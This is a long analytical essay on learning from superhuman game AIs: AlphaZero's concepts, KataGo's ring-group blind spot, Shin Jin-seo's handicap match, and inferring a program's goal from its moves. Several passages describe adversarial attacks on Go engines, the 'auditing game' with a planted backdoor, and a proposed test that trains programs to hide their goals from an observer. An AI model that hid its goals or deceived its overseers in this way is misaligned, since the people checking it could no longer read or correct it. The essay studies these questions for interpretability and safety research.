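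The bishop move illustrates his argument well. Every grandmaster knows how to provoke a pawn move with a bishop. Here, it prepares a queen sacrifice four moves later, which works with the pawn on h6 but loses with it on h7. To be sure of that, a player has to calculate the line and judge the final position correctly.

This explains the low scores before the lesson better than the improvement after it. Players don't get much better at calculating in an hour of studying solutions, but they can quickly change which moves they think are worth calculating. If the examples taught the grandmasters to consider a quiet move that prepares a sacrifice, they learned something useful, although it may have been a general habit rather than one of AlphaZero's concepts. The researchers could have told the two apart with a control group that also saw surprising moves.

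Pairs of look-alike positions would help here, as they would with Go players. One good pair would be the position before the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn on h6 and the same position with the pawn on h7. The published test included no such pairs, as far as the article describes it.

### Concepts without names

In the Lichess forum thread on *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a player called CheckRaiseMate found the research exciting but couldn't see what the two printed positions had in common. He had hoped for an idea that made immediate sense once someone pointed it out. He asked whether a concept that nobody can put into words is a concept at all, or only a random mixture of information in the network.

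The researchers describe the concept as using tactical threats against weaknesses to improve the placement of one's pieces and restrict the opponent's. Another player in the thread thought this was too broad to name. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the examples share or why they form a separate concept.

To understand the concept better, the researchers graphed its relations to named concepts. The strongest links they discuss are with space for White, which fits plans that gain space, and with recapturing, which fits lines in which White gives up material and later wins some back. However, a player couldn't use these links to choose a move.

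A concept can be real without having a name, and the researchers' definition doesn't require one. But without a description, the scores are the only evidence, and there are only four puzzles per concept before the lesson and at most four after it. A clear explanation would be independent evidence, because other players could try it in their own games.

The grandmasters called some ideas "something new" and "not natural", and one said after seeing a solution that the idea was hard to spot. These comments support the claim that the moves were unfamiliar, but they don't show that the players saw several moves as related, which learning a concept would require. The players also wrote down their thoughts in every phase. These notes might show whether they had begun to look for the same thing in different positions, but the researchers withhold the individual answers for privacy reasons.

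### Since the experiment

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with other players. DeepMind can't share AlphaZero or its games, so outsiders can't rerun the original search for concepts, but they could try the method on Leela Chess Zero, which is public. Repeating the test on human players would be easier still, since the supplementary material contains every puzzle the grandmasters saw.

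*DeepMind's AI Learns To Create Original Chess Puzzles, Praised By GMs*, by TarjeiJS, describes a later system that composes chess puzzles meant to be surprising and pleasing. Experts in chess composition judged the puzzles and found some impressive, but their praise doesn't show that solving the puzzles made anyone a better player.

Some summaries overstate the original result. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on LessWrong, says that grandmasters can improve their own play by observing AlphaZero use these concepts. The experiment measured how the four players answered puzzles soon after a lesson. Nobody tested whether they remembered the ideas a month later or used them in a tournament. The post discusses the method mainly because it needs no human labels, and cites the researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should keep working on systems that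 know more than the people studying them.

Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it didn't choose them. In the experiment, the players saw only the lines the researchers had selected. Go professionals already try out their own moves against engines in this way.

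## What experts missed or misread in superhuman play

The best Go engines misjudge a kind of position that a beginner would get right. Researchers had known this for more than three years when Lee Sedol said, in March 2026, that he could no longer doubt an engine's move.

### Groups in the shape of a ring

In Go, a player's stones sometimes form a ring around a small enemy group. If the opponent also surrounds the ring from outside, the ring has to make two eyes or capture something to survive, like any other group. KataGo tends to treat it as safe anyway.

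A team from MIT, Berkeley and the research institute FAR AI discovered how to exploit this by training a program to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a typical game, with KataGo as Black. White opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began to build a square of four stones that looked dead, and Black's stones formed a ring around it. Starting at move 74, White took more than 100 moves to surround the ring. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. Black played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the last move before it.

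The researchers also made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. The change did not affect the best moves or which groups would live, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, that information would return to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again and overestimate how many the group has. This hypothesis would explain why breaking the ring changes the evaluation.

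### Training a program to beat one opponent

In self-play, both sides have the same blind spots, so neither learns to exploit them. The researchers instead had their program play against fixed copies of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The program started from random play and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, then versions with increasing amounts of search.

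The first weakness the program found had little to do with strategy. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the program learned to trick KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the training, the program learned to make rings instead. The second run used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo had.

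The new program won all 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The researchers then took five games that KataGo had lost at a million simulations per move and went back to its last chance to win in each. Even with a billion simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

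The attacking program is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank.

### Kellin Pelrine learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who served as the team's Go expert, studied the attacking program's games and then tried the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo. He then gave it head starts of three, five and nine stones and won each time, though a professional with a nine-stone head start would be practically certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

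He worked in stages. He placed a small group where the engine would surround it, surrounded the engine's ring from outside, and secured the capture before the engine reacted to the danger. He also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. He could tell whether he had achieved each stage's aim by looking at the board, whereas Roycroft had no such aims when he studied the endgame database.

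The attacking program was much less adaptable. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. People have used the attack against both and against several other engines, but the researchers give no human win rates for those games, so the comparison is loose. Pelrine's results are some of the best evidence that a person can learn a concept from a machine, because he used the concept in new positions, without an engine, against opponents he could not otherwise beat.

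He didn't learn to play better Go, though. A competent human opponent would save the ring, so the attack, like Lee Sedol's move 78, is useful only against programs.

### Why experts had not found it

KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals used it to practise and to check their games. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did. Engines were already well known to misread ladders, occasionally overlook that a very large group was about to die, and go wrong in some extremely complicated openings. Wu had dealt with these faults one at a time, by adding handwritten code or extra training positions. Someone may also have seen an engine misjudge a ring, but nobody knew that a player could produce one on purpose in game after game.

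Rings are rare in normal play, so professionals who check their own games with an engine would hardly ever see one. They would also be unlikely to reach one by experimenting, because setting the trap requires moves that reduce the player's chance of winning to less than 1% by the engine's estimate. Someone who uses the engine to choose better moves would give up on such a line long before it worked.

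KataGo had learned something that gives the same answers in ordinary games as the rule beginners know, that an enclosed group with no eyes and no way out will die. Because it was right about almost every group that came up, it was natural to assume that it had learned the rule itself. But only humans judged groups that form a ring correctly, and this was still true after KataGo had been trained for years.

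The researchers also built a position by hand in which Black can win by following one rule. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects them. Otherwise, Black connects any two groups. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. A person who sees the rule doesn't need to calculate further, but KataGo has to find the right reply again at every turn.

### Attempts at repair

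From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, many of which he had chosen by hand. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. The researchers then trained their attacker further against the repaired network, and the attacker started winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from Wu's training and two other fixes. In one, they trained KataGo and its attacker in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. Wu had suggested that the usual kind of network caused the weakness because it works with small areas at a time.

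| Repair | Simulations per move by the repaired program | Games won by a retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer also lost, so the usual kind of network isn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to correct the mistake. They also found an attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move, though it worked less well against deeper search.

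The repairs to KataGo meant that attacks took more computation, and training against any one known attack worked and took little computation. But KataGo did not generalise from the rings it had trained on to slightly different ones, while people find all of them about equally easy to defend against. Human players could still carry out several of the new attacks by hand. None of the repairs tested solved the problem, though these results are from 2024 and current networks may do better.

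### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Pelrine could give an engine a nine-stone handicap because he was exploiting a fault. When the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, faced KataGo at ordinary Go in Seoul in July 2026, he needed a head start. He began each of three games with two stones on the board, which by KataGo's estimates were worth about 18 points and gave him a 99% chance of winning.

| Date | Result | Moves |
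|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had five hours per game. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and had 20 seconds per move. It could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

Before the match, Shin said that humans could not beat an engine in an even game but that three stones would make him the favourite. He planned to avoid fights and protect his 18 points. KataGo's second move in the first game was an unusual approach to one of his corners, which Shin had not expected despite studying the program for a month. He thought the move might have lost KataGo a point, but he told Son that it made his preparation "useless" (*World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He later lost five stones in a corner and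 resigned.

정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*, credits Shin's win in the second game to a strategy he had worked on for more than a month. That must mean his preparation for the whole match, since the second game came only two days after the first. He steered one corner into a 53-move sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in roughly five minutes. He could have ended it more simply, but according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, the long version left KataGo fewer ways to complicate the game. 羊城晚报 identifies the opening as the Flying Dagger, one of the complicated families that Wu had to add to KataGo's training. Shin played the sequence largely from memory, but he used it for his own purpose of reducing the area still in play.

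Shin then departed from his plan and cut through KataGo's stones in the centre. 경향신문 reports that his estimated chance of winning fell to 89% at one point before he regained control. He told Korea JoongAng Daily (*‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*) that he had wanted to attack many times but held back, and that he would not have made the cut if he had been short of time.

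In the third game KataGo opened differently. Shin had practised a reply that led to familiar positions with a high estimated chance of winning, but he told 김 he wanted to try a new path. This time he kept to his plan of a calm game. According to 김, the commentator Park Jung-sang noticed that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in one corner to keep the position simple. Shin said afterwards it had been very hard to give up his own style and play purely defensively (류, 2026, *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’*).

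### The gap after ten years

A 2–1 result over three games is weak evidence of how often Shin would win. A player with a 30% chance in each game would win at least two out of three about one time in five. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin said he wasn't confident that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones. He had never beaten an engine of similar strength with two stones in practice. Other professionals are further behind. 연 reports that KataGo had won a long series of practice games against professionals who started with two stones, and that some lost even with four.

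The gap between the best player in the world and KataGo is probably about two stones at these time limits and on this hardware. That is still very large, since Shin needed a head start roughly ten times the opening lead that decides a game between engines. He also needed to keep the game simple, and he said he couldn't win an even game that way. With no lead to protect, he would have to fight, and KataGo is better at fighting.

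It is harder to say how much the gap has narrowed since 2016. Park believes that without ten years of learning from engines, people would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. He may be right, but nobody played a comparable match in 2016, and the engines have improved too. The professionals' better openings are of limited help against KataGo, which plays those openings at least as well.

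### Three ways to fail to learn from an engine

An expert can study an engine's move closely and still learn nothing useful. The move may depend on too much calculation, nobody may be able to state a reason for it, or the expert may be wrong about the engine's abilities. These problems need different remedies, and a poor test score doesn't show which one is the cause.

An expert who misreads a move because she can't calculate far enough may still know what the engine is trying to do. AlphaZero's bishop move to g5, which prepared a queen sacrifice, may be an example. Explaining the idea to her again won't help, but more time or a simpler position might. In his match with KataGo, Shin couldn't calculate as well as the engine, so he gave up a few points to reach positions where he didn't have to.

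Move 37 was hard for professionals because they had to judge the resulting shapes, and more calculation would not have helped. Endgame databases don't explain their moves. One grandmaster failed to learn the AlphaZero concept of giving up material for space, which is too vague a reason to act on. In cases like these, a player needs many examples, preferably of the same idea, and may develop good judgement that she can't put into words.

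Further study can strengthen a false belief about an engine. A professional who had seen KataGo ignore a threat to a ring-shaped group would probably have decided that the group was safe and looked for the reason, and a strong player can usually find one. Rollouts similarly misled backgammon players into giving up the slot with an opening 2-1, and a stronger program later reversed those results.

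Checking with another engine would not have helped the Go professional much, because Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several others also misjudge ring-shaped groups. She would have had to play the position out against KataGo and try to capture the group herself.

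## What learnable strategies show about reading an AI's goals

DeepMind trained its Go and chess programs to win. Everyone who studied their games knew this, so players never had to work out what the programs were trying to achieve. Winning was the programs' terminal goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Steps towards winning, such as gaining space or trapping a bishop, were instrumental goals.

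Schut and colleagues built this distinction into their search for AlphaZero's concepts. They assumed that the terminal goal is the same in every position and that plans in similar positions share instrumental goals. The concepts they taught the grandmasters were therefore about means. The split in backgammon, the early 3-3 invasion in Go and the pawn on h6 in chess were also about means.

AlphaGo's strategies were easier to learn because professionals knew it was playing to win. In one game that Baker and Fan discuss, AlphaGo took a few points along the second line, and in another it gave up three corners for influence. A professional can ask how each choice helped AlphaGo win. Someone who didn't know the goal might have inferred a preference for territory from the first game and for influence from the second.

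Learning a superhuman program's strategies doesn't show that an expert could have discovered its goal. But AlphaGo's play once puzzled experts because of its exact objective, and that case shows how much moves can reveal about a program's goal.

### Points given away

AlphaGo sometimes gave points away when it was ahead. In the second game against Lee Sedol, commentators thought move 167 was a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the game, suggested reading such moves as "a declaration of victory". Michael Redmond noticed the same habit in AlphaGo's games against itself. The winning side might lead by 2.5 points with 20 moves to go, then play carelessly and win by half a point, the smallest possible margin. When AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by half a point in May 2017, a spectator could easily have thought the two were nearly equal.

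These moves make sense for a program that maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. Some of them make a win safer, as when a player gives up a few points to end a dangerous fight. Others, like those Redmond noticed, give up points without making the win any safer. The game was won either way, so keeping the points would not have raised AlphaGo's chance of winning.

The same objective explains some strange moves in the game AlphaGo lost. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf points to moves 87 and 161 of the fourth game, threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost AlphaGo points or future options. A program designed to maximize its margin would have tried to lose by less. AlphaGo's objective treated a 30-point loss the same as a 3-point loss, so it had no reason to avoid a threat that worked only if Lee ignored it. The explanation is more convincing because it covers odd moves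 in both won and lost positions.

But the experts had been told AlphaGo's objective. DeepMind published the training method in January 2016, before the match, and one of AlphaGo's creators explained that it played to maximize its chance of winning. The experts only had to match puzzling moves to that goal, which is much easier than inferring the goal from the moves.

### What moves can reveal

Suppose a program has to choose between two moves. Move A wins 95% of the time by 1 point, and otherwise loses by 1. Move B wins 80% of the time by 12 points, and otherwise loses by 12. The average margins are:

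$$\text{A: } 0.95\times 1-0.05\times 1=0.9 \qquad \text{B: } 0.80\times 12-0.20\times 12=7.2$$

A program that maximises its chance of winning plays A, and one that maximises its average margin plays B. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption about losses, since B's losses would have to average more than 43 points for the second program to play A.

Programs make mistakes, so a single choice doesn't settle the matter. An observer can update the odds between the two goals like this:

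$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{choice}\mid\text{playing for the win})}{P(\text{choice}\mid\text{playing for the margin})}$$

If a program playing to win picks move A nine times in ten, and one playing for the largest margin picks it one time in ten, each choice of A makes the odds that the program is playing to win nine times higher. Three such choices make them 729 times higher, as long as the programs' mistakes are independent. But a move that gains points usually improves the chance of winning as well, so in most positions the two programs would play the same move. Even a thousand observations of such moves would leave the odds unchanged. A player could therefore learn AlphaGo's entire opening repertoire from these positions without learning which goal it was pursuing.

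Other goals are also consistent with choosing A over B. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a thread on a Go forum, a contributor proposes that the program should take the larger margin whenever this barely lowers its chance of winning, for example by 0.01%. A program with that rule would still choose A, because B lowers the chance of winning by 15 percentage points. It would differ from the real AlphaGo in won endgames, where it would keep points that AlphaGo gives away.

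An experimenter could also change the compensation that White gets for moving second. If the program is Black and White gets 2 extra points, each move's average margin falls by 2, so a program playing for the margin still chooses B. But move A's 1-point wins become 1-point losses, so a program playing for the win switches from A to B. AlphaGo had trained only with compensation of 7.5 points, so its play at another value would have been unreliable, but the test would work with a program that had trained on several values.

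| Observation | Playing for the win | For the win, with margin as tie-break | For the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | Expected | Expected | Only by mistake |
| Wastes points in a won endgame | Possible | Only by mistake | Only by mistake |
| Switches from A to B when White gets 2 more points | Expected | Expected | Only by mistake |
| Plays a move that is both safer and worth more points | Expected | Expected | Expected |

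Some goals are impossible to tell apart by watching a program's choices. A program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss makes the same choices as one that gets +1 and −1, so that difference is harmless. It is more troubling when two goals lead to the same choices in every situation anyone has observed but to different choices in one that hasn't come up yet. An observer can rule out such a difference only by thinking of the situation and producing it.

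Mistakes also make goals harder to read. A program that chooses a move with a smaller winning margin might still be aiming for a large one and have badly misjudged the alternative. In the last 20 moves of a Go game, a professional can rule out such a mistake by counting the score and seeing that the lead is safe. Around move 37, nobody watching could calculate the margin or the chance of winning. People could judge AlphaGo's objective from its moves only late in the game, when they could check its judgement themselves.

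### Slow wins in chess

AlphaZero's chess games raise a similar problem, because its training did not reward faster wins. A program that scored a win in *n* moves at 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> would give 0.97 to a win in 3 moves and 0.67 to a win in 40, so it would choose the faster win. AlphaZero scores both at 1, so it may choose either.

If a program has clearly found a forced win in 3 moves but takes 40, it probably isn't trying to win quickly. Fast wins are much less informative. Short wins are easier for a program's search to find, so a program with no preference for speed will often win fast anyway. A grandmaster who saw only its fast wins could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was trying to win quickly.

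Schut and colleagues mention that AlphaZero's games are longer than human ones. This is consistent with AlphaZero being indifferent to how quickly it wins, but it is weak evidence, because people shorten their games by resigning hopeless positions and agreeing to draws.

### The case for optimism

AlphaZero's developers never showed it a human game, yet linear probes recovered many human concepts from its network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* concludes that researchers should expect to find human-understandable concepts, existing or new, in a wider range of systems than they had thought. The grandmasters later seemed to learn a few ideas that weren't in human games. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

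Been Kim, a DeepMind researcher who worked on the grandmaster study, has since argued that people should learn such concepts and name them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between machine and human concepts to widen as AI becomes superhuman, rather than close. They hope people can keep up by coining words, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin" to avoid describing the same arrangement of pieces every time.

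A useful word has to be specific enough to guide a decision and general enough to use again. One paper gives "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" as an example of a description too broad to help anyone trust or control a system. That description closely resembles the material-for-space concept that one grandmaster failed to learn.

They also recommend new words to guard against wishful thinking. Researchers who find something in a network that resembles human sentiment should call it *sentiment<sub>M</sub>*, with M for machine, as a reminder that the two may differ. If Go players had described a group as "alive according to KataGo" instead of simply alive, someone might have looked sooner for cases where the two meanings differ, such as ring-shaped groups.

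### Teaching a language model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only its numbers until requests using the word produced answers like the ones in a set of examples. They did this separately for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers.

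They measured success as the share of the distance covered between the model's normal behaviour and the examples:

$$\frac{\text{score with the new word}-\text{normal score}}{\text{score of the examples}-\text{normal score}}$$

The new words covered 92% of the distance on average. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. These descriptions covered 83% on average, although nobody had trained the model to describe the words.

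That is encouraging, because a chess program can't describe its concepts at all. But a description that works as a prompt for the model may not help a person understand the concept. The model produced a description of the word for wrong answers that mentioned incomplete answers, truncated sentences and random characters. As a prompt, this was even more effective than the examples, at 127%. A person who read it would have expected broken text, but the researchers had trained the word on incorrect answers.

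An even stranger case involved a word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms, it included "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer", and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models in a way people wouldn't expect. But they relied on their own sense of the word. A person asked for a lack answer might also write something thin, so it would be worth testing this with people.

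In the earlier paper, which comes closest to the subject of goals, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a word, *good<sub>M</sub>*, to stand for a model's own standard of a good answer. They used it to find out what kinds of answers the model rates highly. Such a word could reveal an unnoticed preference, but it would only describe how the model rates answers, and a model may rate one thing highly and act to bring about another.

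### The case for doubt

Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the inside of neural networks, expected that understanding them would get easier for a while and then harder. Evan Hubinger described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate.

On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes instead. As models improve, their concepts become clearer. Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached roughly human ability. Beyond that, he expected their concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien".

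Hubinger thought the decline in the last part might only reflect the limits of an unaided human observer, and that a person helped by other AI systems might keep up. But the person would need to be able to trust those systems, so somebody would have to check their goals too.

In the discussion under Hubinger's post, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall on this curve. Olah said he could only speculate without examining the network, but he supposed it had abstractions that Go players lacked and hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected the decline to be gradual, with concepts that took more and more work to master but were extremely useful to anyone who did. His doubt is therefore milder than the word "alien" suggests.

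### How the two cases fit the evidence

AlphaZero is far better than any human at chess, and its network still contains readable human concepts. This rules out a sudden loss of readability at human level, but not the gradual decline Olah predicted. During training, Stockfish's score for threats became easier and then harder to read from the network, which is the rise and fall he expected. However, whatever replaced that formula may also be an idea that people could understand.

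The history of professional Go fits Olah's expectation of rising effort quite well, since players improved much less in the middle of the game than in the opening. It also fits Kim's view, since players seem to have learned more once they could query an engine. The two views differ mainly on how much people can learn through effort, which nobody has measured.

The grandmaster study can't settle the question either, because the players saw only concepts that had passed the teachability filter. "Not beyond human grasp" therefore fairly describes some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but is unsupported for the rest. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim base their description of the concepts as "alien, but learnable" on the same four players.

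Even fully learning an AI's concepts would not establish what its goal is. A grandmaster who perfectly understood AlphaZero's idea of board control would know little about whether it was trying to win, to win by a large margin or to win quickly, because board control helps with all three. The more final goals an instrumental goal could serve, the less people can infer from it about which one the AI has.

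### Where the comparison with games breaks down

A player who thinks she has learned a strategy from a program can use it and see whether her results improve. She has no comparable way to confirm a guess about the program's goal. She can check whether the guess predicts the program's next choices, but correct predictions also support every other goal that would have led to the same choices. For game programs, people can find the goal in the design. DeepMind chose AlphaGo's reward, and the program's search picks moves using explicit estimates of the chance of winning. A language model has no such component. Its developers know how they rewarded it in training, but it may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same rewards.

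Game programs also choose their moves without regard to whether people will later study them. Nothing in AlphaZero's training, for example, rewarded it for seeming to have a goal other than winning. Poker programs are a partial exception, because they mix their actions so that opponents can't work out their cards. But the opponents still know that the programs are playing for chips.

Language models can adapt to the person they are talking to, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this ability for teaching. A model would keep track of what its user knows and explain itself accordingly. The paper describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, give a new concept a name, and build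 puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. This would address weaknesses of the grandmaster study, where every player had to infer unnamed concepts from a few fixed examples.

The same ability would make a deceptive model harder to read, since a system that can predict what its user believes can produce an explanation the user will accept. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on cooperative models and may miss important behaviour in deceptive ones, and they consider direct inspection of the network better suited to auditing for hidden goals. They also suggest questioning a model while altering its internal activity, then comparing its explanations with the observed effects. This might expose a false explanation, but the proposal has no results so far.

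Language models have one advantage for people trying to interpret them, which is that they learn from human text and so start with human words and concepts, which AlphaZero had to rediscover. Yet at least two language models respond to the ordinary English word "lack" in a way that surprised the people studying them. Human text also contains many explanations of why people do things, and a language model can use these alone to produce a sensible account of its aims, whether or not the account is true. Grandmasters studying AlphaZero had only its moves to interpret, so they didn't have to judge whether an account like this was true.

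### A test for goals

Researchers could test whether people can read a superhuman program's goal by planting a goal in it. Hubinger describes a similar exercise that Olah's team used, called the "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher then has to find the change with tools for inspecting the network, without looking at its errors.

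For a version modelled on the grandmaster study, researchers could train Go programs that differ only in their reward. One group would be rewarded for winning, another for winning with margin as a tie-break, a third for margin, and a fourth for winning quickly. Using a small board would reduce the computation needed. Because the researchers would know each program's reward, they would have the confirmation that is missing in real cases.

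Players would first predict a program's moves in positions where the four goals favour different choices. They would then study the moves it made and the lines it considered, and predict its moves in new positions. A control group would study the same number of positions, but ones where all four goals favour the same move. If both groups improved equally, the players would probably have learned the program's style without learning its goal.

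Each player would also have to name each program's goal, with some players choosing from a list of four. Someone who guessed from the list for twelve programs would get about three right, and would get seven or more right only about one time in seventy. Picking from a list is much easier than working without one, so other players should describe the goal in their own words. Some of the programs should have ordinary rewards, to show how often players see a hidden purpose where there is none.

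Researchers could run this test with club players instead of world champions, because the program only has to be stronger than the person reading it. That would let them recruit enough people for a proper comparison. They could also use versions of a program saved at different points in training, from weaker than the reader to much stronger. If players identified the goals of weak programs but failed with strong ones, that would support Olah's doubt in a form that matters for safety. A success rate that stayed steady as the programs got stronger would favour the optimists, at least for programs that don't adjust their play to the person reading them.

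In a later round, the researchers could train the programs to hide their goals. They would train a second network to identify each program's goal from its games, and give the program an extra reward whenever this network guessed wrong. The drop in players' scores would give a first estimate of how much harder a goal is to read when the program has been trained to hide it.
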